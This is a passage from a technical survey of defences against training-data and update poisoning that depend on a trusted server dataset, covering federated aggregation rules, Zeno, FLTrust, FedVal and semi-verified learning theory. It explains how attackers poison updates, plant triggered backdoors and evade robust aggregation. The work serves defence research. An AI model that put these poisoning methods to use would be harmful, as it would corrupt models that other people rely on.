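# What defences against training-time attacks assume about the server's trusted data

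## What trusted server data is and what it is used for

A trusted set is a collection of examples that a defender assumes are clean and uses to judge other data, or other people's contributions to a model. Defenders use it against poisoning, which means tampering with training data or the training process so that the finished model misbehaves. Poisoning is a risk wherever a model learns from unvetted sources, such as web pages or strangers' phones. Many defences rely on a trusted set of perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples. How well they work depends on what the set contains, and "small and clean" only loosely describes what they need.

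### One round of federated learning

Much of the research on trusted sets concerns federated learning, in which many clients (phones, say, or hospitals) train one model together while each keeps its data to itself. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google for phones, whose owners' photos and messages are useful for training but too private to collect. A server coordinates the work in rounds of three steps:

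1. The server sends the current model to the clients, or to a random sample of them.
2. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends back an update: the change that this training made to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
3. The server combines the updates by some formula, the aggregation rule, and applies the result to the model.

The aggregation rule that McMahan and colleagues proposed, FedAvg, is a weighted average. If client *i* holds *n_i* of the *N* training examples and sends the update *g_i*, the server applies

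*g* = Σ (*n_i* / *N*) · *g_i*

so a client with twice the data counts twice as much. The server never sees the data. That protects the clients' privacy, and it also means that the server cannot check how a client arrived at its update.

An average offers no protection against even one bad contribution. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this for every weighted average. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant that may send anything.) An attacker that wants the average to equal some vector *U* subtracts the other clients' weighted contributions from *U*, divides the result by its own weight and sends that. For example, if nine of ten equally weighted clients send +1 for some parameter, an attacker controlling the tenth can make the average −5 by sending −59. The exact calculation requires knowledge of the other updates, but an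 attacker without it can still scale up its own update until it outweighs the rest.

Limiting the size of updates would not be enough. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, trained a simple handwritten-digit classifier across 40 machines, 5% of which had false labels (every 0 marked as 9, every 1 as 8, and so on). Those machines sent values of ordinary size, but accuracy under plain averaging still fell from 88.0% to 76.8%.

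### Kinds of poisoning

Those machines illustrate data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts examples or labels and the client then computes its update normally. In update poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly, which allows more freedom. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) point out in *FLTrust* that an attacker can turn any data poisoning attack into an attack on updates by computing the update that the poisoned data would produce. The attacker can then change that update further.

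Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack tries to make the model wrong on as many inputs as possible. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's answer only when an input carries a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and leaves its behaviour otherwise unchanged. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a malicious client can plant a backdoor while the shared model stays as accurate as before on its main task. Any honest accuracy test will therefore reveal an untargeted attack, but it may miss a backdoor.

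### Rules that count on an honest majority

The earliest defences replaced the average with a rule that is harder for attackers to skew. Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, adopts the single update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *n* is the number of clients and *f* the number of attackers to withstand. The trimmed mean drops the *k* largest and *k* smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. The median takes the middle value of each parameter. In Yin and colleagues' digit experiment, the trimmed mean brought accuracy back to 86.9% and the median to 87.2%.

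All three need an honest majority. With *f* attackers among *n* clients, Krum's guarantee requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, and the trimmed mean needs *k* to be at least *f* and less than *n*/2. The median fails once attackers supply half the values. These conditions are hard to meet in small networks. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of federations of four to six hospitals, notes that Krum needs at least five hospitals to tolerate one attacker. It also shows that an honest majority of clients may not be enough when the rule weights them by data size. In one network of six, a single hospital held 53.4% of the training data, so the weighted median copied that hospital's update in full, even when the hospital turned hostile.

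An honest majority is not sufficient either. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five numbers is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction. Attacks designed for a particular aggregation rule do much more damage. Gong, one of the FLTrust researchers, presents a comparison in the talk *Secure Federated Learning* in which the best available data poisoning raised Krum's error rate only from 0.23 to 0.24. An attack on the updates raised it to 0.85, even though the attacker knew only the data on the clients it controlled.

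### Why uneven data gives attackers cover

Krum and the median both treat an update as suspect if it is far from the others. That makes sense if honest clients send similar updates, and the original proofs by Blanchard and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Federated learning rarely meets this assumption. McMahan and colleagues considered it a defining feature of the setting that no single user's data represent the population. A phone whose owner writes in a language few others use will send an update far from the rest, and so may an attacker. The server therefore can't discard outliers without losing unusual honest clients, and tolerating more of them leaves room for attackers.

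Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, illustrated the problem with a toy case in which an odd number of clients hold the values +1 and −1 alternately. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1, which describes about half the clients and ignores the others. The same thing happened in training. With 20 clients, no attackers and an unbalanced set of digits split unevenly among the clients, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. Krum and the median had learned only the two or three most common digits.

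Karimireddy and colleagues then built an attack on this weakness in which the malicious clients simply copy one honest client. No inspection of the updates can separate the copies from the original, because they are identical, but the copies give one client's data far too much weight. With 5 attackers among 25 clients, Krum fell to 37.33% and the median to 64.27%, while plain averaging, supposedly the defenceless option, held at 92.73%. (A newer rule that clips updates around a running guess held up nearly as well, at 91.53%.)

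Their remedy was to average the updates in small random groups before applying the robust rule. The group averages differ less from one another than the individual updates do, but one attacker corrupts its whole group's average, so with groups of *s* updates, the corrupted share can be up to *s* times larger. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) still lists this lower tolerance for attackers as a drawback of such fixes.

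### The trusted set and its three uses

Cao and colleagues trace these failures to a single cause. Any client could be malicious from the server's point of view, so the server can't rely on anything it receives to judge the rest. A trusted set gives the server a reference that doesn't come from the clients. In principle, it also removes the need for an honest majority, since the server no longer judges updates by whether they agree with each other. *FL-OA* (2026) credits defences of this kind with that advantage, but adds that the need for a clean set at the server limits their use in practice.

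Defenders use trusted sets in three ways, and the name of the set changes with the use. A validation set is used to measure loss, the numerical penalty for a model's wrong predictions. In *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018), the server tries out each client's update, measures how far it lowers the loss on a few examples, and averages only the updates that score best. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) adapts a similar test from an older defence for centrally held data, which discards training examples that make the model worse. The adapted test discards clients' updates instead.

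When the trusted set is used as a root dataset, the server trains on it, much as a client would, and compares the clients' updates with the resulting reference update. FLTrust, the best-known method of this type, gives a client more weight the more closely the direction of its update matches that of the server's. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) still uses this approach and keeps FLTrust's requirement of a small trusted dataset at the server.

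The remaining use is in training without clients, where a developer holds all the training data in one place but got it from the web or from vendors. The developer may want to find the poisoned examples or repair a model that has already learned from them. In this setting, the trusted set is called the base set. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, observe that most defences of this kind assume that a clean base set is available. For instance, some methods for finding false labels search for the examples whose removal most improves accuracy on the clean set.

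### What "clean and representative" bundles together

These methods are usually described as needing trusted data that are clean and representative, or just clean. In fact they require more than that, and the requirements are sometimes inconsistent within one paper. For example, Cao and colleagues require a root dataset free of poisoning and allow its distribution to differ from that of the clients' data, but their mathematical guarantee assumes that both are drawn independently from the same distribution. It helps to separate five properties of trusted data, because a dataset can have any one of them and lack another.

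*Integrity* means that no attacker has tampered with the examples or their labels, or influenced which examples went into the set. Even a very small lapse can severely weaken a defence. When Zeng and colleagues put one poisoned image into a base set of 100, the share of poisoned data that one detector caught fell from 99.95% to 3.11%.

*Representativeness* means that the trusted set matches the population the model is supposed to learn. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) describes experiments with a deliberate mismatch, in which the server had synthetic letters in a single case while many of the clients' classes mixed capitals and small letters. No choice of dataset fully removes the problem of mismatch. McMahan and colleagues argued for federated learning because the data a company can easily obtain differ from the data people produce on their phones.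 Wikipedia text, for example, differs from chat messages. A trusted set that the server assembles is likely to consist of such easily obtained data.

*Independence* requires that the process being judged did not choose the trusted data and that attackers cannot tune their contributions to it. The first requirement failed when Zeng and colleagues used a model trained on the contaminated data to help pick clean examples. Against some attacks, the picks were worse than random. To prevent tuning, the server in Zeno draws its test examples only after the updates have arrived, so clients cannot fit their updates to them. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a design for detecting intrusions in oilfield networks, publishes the reference direction it derives from its root dataset, and therefore assumes that attackers adapt to that direction.

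*Coverage* means that the set contains inputs on which the attack would show. In Cao and colleagues' results, a backdoored digit classifier trained with FedAvg gave the attacker's answer on every targeted image, but its error rate on normal images was 0.02, compared with 0.04 for the model trained without any attack. A server that checked accuracy on ordinary digits would have rated the backdoored model as better. Making the set more representative would not have helped, because ordinary digits do not carry the trigger.

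*Sufficient size* depends on the use. A dataset can be large enough to judge updates but far too small to learn from. With a root dataset of 100 digits, FLTrust reached an error rate of 0.05, while a model trained on those 100 alone had an error rate of 0.21. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the server can score updates on a single example, and their experiments used four. Zeng and colleagues estimate that the server needs to hold less than 1% of the full dataset. These figures are encouraging, but they come from benchmarks with a few common classes. If one input in a hundred is of some rare kind, a random sample of 100 examples has about a 37% chance of containing none of that kind.

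## Why a few verified examples help when most data may be false

A trusted set too small to learn from can still be used to choose between answers learned from untrusted data. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) develops a theory of when this is possible. The paper deals with data points held in one place, but similar reasoning applies to clients' updates and explains how a defence such as Zeno can tolerate a faulty majority.

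### The semi-verified model

In the semi-verified model of Charikar and colleagues, a learner receives *n* data points. A fraction α of them are independent draws from the distribution the learner wants to know about. The rest can be anything, including points that an attacker chose after seeing those draws, and the learner does not know which are which. It also receives *k* verified points, far fewer than *n*, that are guaranteed to come from the same distribution. The aim is to estimate some property of the distribution, such as its mean, better than the verified points alone would allow.

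Without the verified points, the learner can't reliably find a single answer once α is one half or less. Suppose half the points are real and centre on 0, and an attacker gives the other half exactly the same shape, centred on 100. The pool would look the same if the real points were the ones around 100. Any formula applied to the pool therefore gives the same result in both cases, and that result must be badly wrong in at least one of them. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. If only a quarter of the points are real, the attacker can build three such false clusters. This symmetry is the basic reason why Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all need an honest majority.

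### From a list of answers to one answer

Even when most of the data may be false, the learner can return a short list of answers with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning. It works because false points that resemble the real ones can bias the answer only a little, while those that differ a lot form groups of their own. The learner can then use the verified points to pick an answer from the list.

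For example, a learner might have 4,000 points in four equal clusters centred on −30, −10, 10 and 30, each with a standard deviation of 1, and only one cluster is real. The mean of the pool is about 0, where there are no points, but the learner can easily list the four centres. If it then receives a single verified point at 9.2, it picks the cluster centred on 10, which is 0.8 away, because every other centre is more than 19 away. A mistake would require a verified point more than 10 standard deviations from its own mean, which happens less than once in 10²² draws. The verified point alone would typically misestimate the real cluster's mean by about 1, while the average of the 1,000 points in the chosen cluster is typically off by about 0.03.

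One point is enough here because the candidates are so far apart. Suppose instead that two candidates are one standard deviation apart, and the learner picks whichever is nearer to the average of its *k* verified points. That average has a standard deviation of 1/√*k*, and the learner picks wrongly if the average falls more than halfway towards the wrong candidate. The learner needs 11 points to keep the chance of this error to 5%. In general, it needs about 10.8/Δ² points, where Δ is the distance between the candidates in standard deviations. That is 44 points at half a standard deviation and over 1,000 at a tenth.

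The length of the list matters much less. Charikar and colleagues expect about a constant times log *m* verified points to be enough to choose among *m* candidates. With 10 rivals, each one standard deviation from the truth, 27 points are enough to keep the chance of a wrong choice to 5%, and with 1,000 rivals, 61 are enough. A method that works with *k* verified points can also produce a list for a learner that has none. The learner runs the method repeatedly, each time treating a random group of *k* untrusted points as verified. After about (1/α)^*k* groups, it has probably drawn one that is entirely real, so one of its answers is probably good.

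### How much the untrusted data add

The rivals in the example were easy to reject because they were 20 standard deviations away. A better strategy for the attacker is to put the false points where a few verified ones are not enough to expose them. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) shows how effective this is in one dimension. In its model, each point has its own known probability of being corrupt. If that probability is above one half, an attacker can make normally distributed data look exactly the same for two different means, so a learner has to rely on its cleaner points to distinguish them. In the worst case, adding a mostly false pool of one-dimensional data therefore improves on the estimate from the verified points alone by at most a constant factor.

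The real gain comes with many dimensions. The average of *k* verified points in *d* dimensions is off by about σ√(*d*/*k*), where σ is the standard deviation in each direction. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 verified points, that is 10σ. Charikar and colleagues prove that, given at least *d*/α untrusted points, a learner can produce a list of about 1/α candidate means, at least one of which has an error of order

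σ √(log(2/α) / α)

This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, which matters for federated learning because an update has as many dimensions as the model has parameters. For models whose loss depends on the data through a single weighted sum, the paper proves a guarantee that needs only one verified point. The paper also includes a simple case of linear classification where its general bound is essentially no better than what a model that has learned nothing achieves.

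A further limitation is that the best answer on a short list may still be rather poor. For normally distributed data, if the length of the list is at most polynomial in 1/α, an error of order √log(1/α) standard deviations is unavoidable, however much data there is. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked whether a longer list could do better. They studied normal data with the same known spread in every direction and proved that a list of length

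*L* = exp(O(log²(1/α) / ε²))

can contain an answer within any chosen distance ε of the true mean. They also proved that a list of roughly this length is necessary. Again, the length does not depend on the number of dimensions.

On the order of log *L*/ε² verified points, or log²(1/α)/ε⁴, are enough to pick from this list. Using verified points alone would take about *d*/ε² of them. If a quarter of the pool is real and the target is ε = 0.1, the untrusted data reduce this number only above about 190 dimensions, ignoring constants. But the algorithm is very far from practical. Even at ε = 0.5, again ignoring constants, the list has about 2,200 entries and the guarantee requires more than 10⁹⁰⁰ untrusted points. It is also unclear whether so many verified points are needed, because the matching lower bound is on the length of the list. Chaudhuri and colleagues left open the question of the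 best achievable rates for semi-verified learning, and Chen and colleagues answer only part of it.

### When almost nobody is reliable

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, pushed α much lower by using the fact that each source usually supplies several pieces of data. In their setting, *n* items each have a true yes-or-no value, and each evaluator judges *r* items picked at random. A fraction α of the evaluators are reliable, with a probability *p* of getting any one item wrong. The learner can recover nearly all the true values, given a fixed number of verified ones, as long as

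α > 1 / (2 − 2*p*)^*r*

If everyone judges ten items and reliable evaluators make no mistakes, one reliable evaluator in a little under 1,024 is enough. If reliable evaluators get 10% of items wrong, about one in 357 is needed.

The proof starts by counting the 2^*r* possible patterns of answers to any *r* items. Under the condition above, the correct pattern appears in more than a 1/2^*r* share of the responses, whatever the unreliable evaluators do. The patterns cannot all exceed that share, so the learner can rule out at least one pattern for every group of *r* items. Combining these exclusions leaves only a limited number of substantially different overall answers, however large *n* is. For example, if the remaining patterns for every pair of items are yes-yes and no-no, then the items are either all yes or all no, and one verified value shows which. At or below the threshold, the unreliable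 evaluators can make every pattern equally common, so the responses contain no information.

The result requires on the order of *n*^*r* evaluators. With 100 items and ten judgements each, that is about 10²⁰. I read the result as showing how little honesty is needed in principle, not as a practical method.

The learner in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) needs far fewer responses because it chooses which examples to verify. Hired workers label the data, and most of them may be malicious or mistaken. In a survey the paper cites, more than 60% of respondents wrongly took Philadelphia for the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 20% of the workers are honest and those workers err at most 1% of the time. A wrong label can then attract at most about 80.2% of the workers on average, so stronger agreement indicates a correct label. Where agreement is weaker, the learner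 asks a trusted expert and drops the workers who answered wrongly, so malicious workers must either label correctly or risk exposure. The number of questions for the expert stays constant as the dataset grows, but the expert has to be right every time.

### Weighting sources by their distance from a reference set

These theorems mostly concern idealised problems. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) turns the same idea into a practical method for data from several sources, such as laboratories or websites. The learner has a small reference set and weights each source by how closely its data match that set.

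Their measure of mismatch is the discrepancy *d_i* of source *i*, the largest gap between average loss on the source and average loss on the reference set for any model the learner might consider. To estimate it for yes-or-no tasks, the learner flips the labels of one dataset and trains a classifier on both together. A classifier that fits the combined data well must do well on one original dataset and badly on the other, so the two differ. If the datasets match, no such classifier exists.

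The learner then chooses weights *w_i* that add up to 1 and minimise

Σ *w_i d_i* + λ √(Σ *w_i*² / *m_i*)

where *m_i* is the number of examples from source *i*. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set. The second favours spreading the weight over many examples, which reduces random error. A very large λ amounts to trusting everyone in proportion to their data, and λ = 0 puts all the weight on the closest source. The learner sets λ by testing different values on the reference set, so that set influences the result twice.

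Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on reviews of 957 Amazon products. For each product in turn, they used 100 of its reviews as the reference set and 100 reviews of every other product as untrusted sources, and trained a model to classify reviews as positive or negative. The method's average error was 0.289, a modest improvement on 0.301 for training on the reference set alone and 0.312 for training on all the data. The robust averages had errors of 0.325 to 0.329, worse than both of these simple approaches.

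Another experiment covered 510 combinations of image task and corruption type, with 59 untrusted sources and a reference set of 500 images. With 50 sources corrupted, the method clearly beat training on the reference set alone in 442 combinations and roughly tied in the other 68. With all 59 corrupted, it tied in all 510. So a corrupted majority did little harm, and the method relied on the reference set when the sources held nothing useful.

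The corruptions were simple ones like shuffled labels and blurred images, though, and a careful attacker would be harder to catch. If an attacker poisons 2% of a source's examples and losses lie between 0 and 1, the true discrepancy rises by at most 0.02. With a reference set of 100 examples, random error in a measured loss can easily exceed that, so a backdoor that needs few poisoned examples could go unnoticed.

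The method also cannot distinguish false data from data that are merely different. In another experiment, the target was a book, and the sources treated as bad were genuine reviews of products such as USB drives. Giving them little weight was sensible because only that book mattered for the task. In federated learning, where the model should serve every client, the same rule would penalise honest clients with unusual data, as Krum and the median do.

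### What "verified" assumes

The guarantee that verified points come from the true distribution requires both integrity and representativeness, two of the five properties from the previous section. Konstantinov and Lampert make the same assumption about their reference set, and Meister and Valiant require the verified items to be a random selection. In practice, "verified" usually means someone has checked the examples and their labels, which is evidence of integrity but not of representativeness.

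Suppose that, in the earlier example with two candidates, every verified point is genuine but they all come from a part of the population whose mean lies 0.6 standard deviations towards the rival. With 11 verified points, the learner now picks the wrong candidate 63% of the time. Collecting more points in the same way makes this error more likely. With 100 points it happens 84% of the time, and with 1,000 almost always.

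A failure of integrity can be just as damaging. In the example with four clusters, an attacker who plants the single verified point chooses the answer. With 11 points and two candidates, one planted point 12 standard deviations out shifts the average by about 1.1 standard deviations, enough to turn a correct choice into a wrong one. The learner could use the median of its verified points instead, but that only works if most of them are genuine, so it would again be assuming an honest majority, this time within the trusted set.

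Chaudhuri and colleagues provide a way to calculate the cost of imperfect checking, since verified points in their model can have a small probability of being corrupt instead of none. For data confined to a ball of radius *R*, they prove that the best achievable squared error is, up to a constant factor,

*R*² · min over *t* of (1/*N*(*t*) + *t*²)

where *N*(*t*) is the number of points whose probability of being corrupt is at most *t*. The learner can reach this rate by averaging those points and discarding the rest. For a verified set on its own, the first term is the error from having few points and the second is the error from corruption. With 100 points, the two are equal at a corruption rate of 10%. With 10,000 points, they are equal at 1%. Beyond that, verifying more examples to the same standard brings little improvement, and a defender would do better to check them more carefully.

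To use this result, the defender needs at least a rough upper bound on how often its checks fail, which Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest estimating from past performance. The result also accounts only for corrupted data. Their model assumes that every uncorrupted point is drawn from the true distribution, so the formula can't estimate the harm from a verified set that is clean but skewed.

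## Scoring updates by their loss on the server's data

The most direct way to use a trusted set is to try out a contribution and check whether it improves the model. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did this for email in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), long before federated learning. They studied SpamBayes, a filter that learns from past mail how strongly each word suggests spam. An attacker can send messages full of ordinary words so that the filter, after learning them as spam, also flags legitimate messages containing those words. When such messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

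Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) trains a spam filter on 20 messages, trains it again with the suspect message added, and compares the two versions on 50 other messages. It repeats this five times with new samples and discards the suspect message if adding it clearly harms the filter's accuracy on average. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A simple cutoff therefore caught every attack message without a false alarm. The 50 test messages came from the same pool as the training mail, so the method relies on that pool being mostly clean.

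RONI failed against a narrower attack meant to block one future message, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in a targeted message could change the filter's decision on 60% of such messages. RONI could not distinguish this spam from other spam because the 50 test messages did not include the bid.

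### How Zeno scores an update

Zeno applies the same idea to updates. Let *x* be the current model, *u* a client's update, γ the step size and *f* the average loss on a few of the server's examples. Zeno treats updates as gradients, which point towards higher loss, so the server subtracts them. The score is

score(*u*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − γ*u*) − ρ‖*u*‖²

The first two terms measure how far the loss would fall if the server applied this update alone. The last term is a penalty for the update's squared length, with a small weight ρ. In each round, the server

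1. sends out the model and waits for all *m* updates,
2. draws new examples and scores every update on them,
3. drops the *b* updates with the lowest scores, and
4. averages the other *m* − *b* and applies the result.

The number dropped must be at least the number of faulty clients, and it can be more than half of all clients. Xie and colleagues base their guarantee on how the updates rank. The update in third place overall, for example, scores at least as high as the third-best honest update, so any faulty update the server keeps has done at least as well on the server's examples as some honest one.

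Suppose a model has a single parameter *x* and the true loss is *x*²/2, so the best value is 0. Currently *x* = 1, the step size is 0.1 and ρ is 0.0005. An honest client sends +1, which would move *x* to 0.9 and lower the loss from 0.5 to 0.405. Its score is 0.095 − 0.0005 = 0.0945. An attacker sends −1, which would move *x* to 1.1 and raise the loss to 0.605, for a score of −0.1055. The server keeps the honest update.

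If the server's examples are centred on 2 instead, it measures (*x* − 2)²/2. The two scores swap, and the server keeps the attacker's update even though all its examples are genuine. This kind of error tends to come late in training. If *x* had started at 5, the server's loss and the true loss would both have fallen as *x* decreased to about 2. A skewed set can therefore seem to work well for most of the training and then stop the model short of the best value.

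### What Zeno's guarantee requires

Xie and colleagues prove that training with Zeno converges about as fast as training without faulty clients. Besides the usual conditions on the loss and on honest updates, the proof requires that the server's measured loss equal the global loss on average and that the server draw its examples after the updates arrive. When clients hold different data, the proof applies only if the server knows the entire dataset, which excludes most federated learning. Xie and colleagues give the example of volunteer computing, where a coordinator hands out parts of a dataset it already has.

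The claim that a single example is enough depends on the proof's conclusion that noise in the measured loss does not slow convergence. The proof has a gap at this step because it averages over the samples the server might have drawn as if the choice of updates did not depend on the sample, but the server uses the sample to make that choice.

In the one-parameter model, let the loss on an example *z* be (*x* − *z*)²/2, where *z* is −10 or 10 with equal probability. The true loss, which is the average over *z*, is still lowest at *x* = 0. With *x* = 1 and the same two updates, a server that draws a single example chooses the attacker's update whenever it draws 10, which is half the time. A round therefore raises the true loss by 0.005 on average, whereas the theorem guarantees a fall of roughly 0.045. With 100 examples per round, the server still chooses the attacker's update about 16% of the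 time.

Real images are evidently less contradictory than that. Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 20 clients that each used 100 images per round. The server scored updates on four images. Zeno still worked when the server used only one, and larger samples helped only slightly.

With 8 of the 20 clients training on false labels, Zeno did about as well as Krum, and with 12 it did much better than Krum, the median or plain averaging. In another test, the faulty clients all sent the same reversed gradient. With 12 faulty clients, only Zeno kept training from diverging. With 8, even plain averaging did well, because the reversed gradients were of ordinary size and the honest clients' gradients outweighed them.

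Training with Zeno also made reasonable progress when the clients held different data and some had false labels. But the server drew its four images afresh each round from the whole dataset, so its trusted set was far larger than four images.

### Zeno++ and the move from ranking to a threshold

In *Zeno++* (2019), Xie and colleagues adapted the method to systems in which the server applies each update as soon as it arrives and so has nothing to rank it against. The server computes a gradient *v* on its validation set, rescales the client's update *g* to the same length, and accepts it if

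γ⟨*v*, *g*⟩ − ρ‖*g*‖² ≥ −γε

where ε sets how lenient the test is. The inner product ⟨*v*, *g*⟩ is positive when the two vectors are less than 90 degrees apart, and γ times this product approximates the fall in loss without a separate measurement for every update. This makes Zeno++ a close relative of methods that compare clients with a reference update. With the paper's settings, the cutoff is close to 90 degrees when *v* is long. Once *v* is shorter than about 0.31, even an update in exactly the opposite direction passes, though the rescaling keeps it short.

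The proof for Zeno++ assumes that the validation set is close to the training set, and the allowed difference between their gradients adds to the error bound. In the experiments, the server set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training images for validation. When 8 of 10 clients sent their gradients multiplied by −10, the model made reasonable progress and did much better than one trained on the 2,500 images alone. However, Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest updates. Xie and colleagues suggest getting the validation data from a trusted third party, or from trusted clients who add noise to protect their privacy.

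### Leaving one client out

Zeno tests each update alone, while the defences from Fang and colleagues are closer to RONI and test how each client changes the combined result. The server runs its aggregation rule with and without the client and compares the two models on a validation set. Error Rate based Rejection (ERR) removes the clients that raise the error rate most, and Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) removes those that raise the loss most. Each removes a fixed number of clients, which should be an upper bound on the number of attackers. Union removes any client that either method would remove.

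Fang and colleagues tested these rules on handwritten digits, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 validation examples. The table gives the final models' error rates. The attacks were designed against either Krum or the trimmed mean.

| Aggregation rule | Attack designed for | No attack | Attack, no rejection | ERR | LFR | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
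| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Median | Krum | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

LFR fully undid the attack designed for the trimmed mean. Against the attack designed for Krum, none of the rules came close to restoring Krum's performance, and all of them made the trimmed mean and the median worse. Fang and colleagues attribute the worse results to the removal of honest clients.

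The design suggests two further reasons. With 100 validation examples, the error rate can only change in steps of 0.01, and leaving out one client in 100 will often not change it at all, so ERR gets little information about each client. Leaving out one client at a time is also a poor test for attackers who act together. The attack on Krum makes the malicious updates very similar to one another. If the server leaves one out, Krum can pick another that is nearly the same, so no single attacker appears to do any harm.

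### Scoring each class separately

Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, wanted a method that did not need to know the number of attackers and did not discard clients with rare but useful data. (An unrelated fairness method in *Towards Multi-Objective Statistically Fair Federated Learning* (2022) has the same name.) Their server measures the loss of every client's model on each class separately and gives client *d* the score

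*S_d* = Σ_*k* [ *B_k* · *s* · (*L̄_k* − *L_k,d*) / *D_k* + *C* · *s* ]

Here *L_k,d* is the client's loss on class *k*, *L̄_k* is the average over all clients, and *D_k* measures the spread of the losses. The factor *B_k* is 1 for most classes and larger for classes on which the clients' models do worse than average. The constants *s* and *C* were both 3 in the experiments. With these values and a *B_k* of 1, a client with average loss on a class gets 9 points for it, and one whose loss exceeds the average by three times *D_k* gets none. The server then averages the updates, weighted by score.

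FedVal still converged with 80% of clients malicious, while LFR and a version of Krum that averages several updates both failed at 40%. The server needed only one example per class to defend against an attack on overall accuracy, and 75 examples in total to defend against clients that labelled every horse as a deer. Valadi and colleagues call this second attack a backdoor, but it has no trigger and affects all horses, so ordinary pictures of horses expose it.

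FedVal also helped with rare classes. In a collection of handwriting from 3,597 people, each digit was about four times as common as each letter. FedVal raised accuracy on lower-case letters from 32% under plain averaging to 53%. Its validation set, like the test set, had equal numbers of each class, so the trusted data deliberately represented the goal of the training rather than the clients' data. LFR's validation set had the same uneven mix as the training data, which may explain part of FedVal's advantage over it.

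Because FedVal compares each client with the average, a malicious client can send a very bad update to shift that average and make its accomplices look better. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but consider it mostly irrelevant to classification.

### Recent methods and clients with unusual data

Two methods from 2025 use the losses themselves to decide how many clients to keep. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, split the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group and average the low-loss group. They illustrate the reasoning with a server that keeps only the model with the lowest measured loss. If the measured loss is always within δ of the true loss, the chosen model's true loss is at most 2δ above the honest clients' average, whatever the attackers send. Adding examples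 to the server's data reduces the part of δ due to chance, but not the part due to skew.

This method reached 98.4% accuracy on handwritten digits when 5 of 10 clients used false labels and all clients held similar data. The version of Krum that averages several updates reached 49.8%. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) handles uneven data differently. The server sorts the clients' models by loss, starts with the lowest-loss model and keeps adding the next one to the average as long as the average's loss falls. FedGreed still reached 96.8% on the digits with moderately uneven data and 8 of 10 clients using false labels.

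The defence failed when the clients' data were very uneven and the attackers added random noise to their updates. On CIFAR-10, three such attackers among ten clients reduced accuracy to 10.2%, about the level of random guessing, compared with 63.4% when the data were only moderately uneven. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a client with data from only a few classes barely lowers the loss on the server's data, so its update may score no better than noise. The server scored models on 5,000 images, half of the standard test set, so the size and quality of its trusted data did not cause the failure.

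An honest client fares even worse if the server has no data like the client's. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) describes this as a weakness of every score based on error or loss. It proposes adding a score based on counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would change the model's answer. Counterfactuals reveal something about what a client's model has learned even when the validation set is biased.

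*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) addresses the same problem by not requiring updates to improve accuracy on the server's 1,000 examples, since an honest update from unusual data may lower it. Instead, the method takes each update's change in accuracy, subtracts the median change among that round's clients, and divides by a measure of the spread. This penalises clients with unusual data less, but it again requires most clients in the round to be honest, because otherwise the median is not a sound standard.

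*VARS-FL* (2026), which uses loss to select clients for training, reports that replacing its validation set with one that had equal numbers of each class made little difference. The paper attributes this to using the difference between two losses on the same set rather than the loss itself. Using a difference doesn't protect against a skewed set in general, because Zeno also uses one, and a skewed set reversed it in the one-parameter example. The test changed only how common each class was, which is a milder problem than a class that is missing or looks different.

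### Why a backdoor can pass

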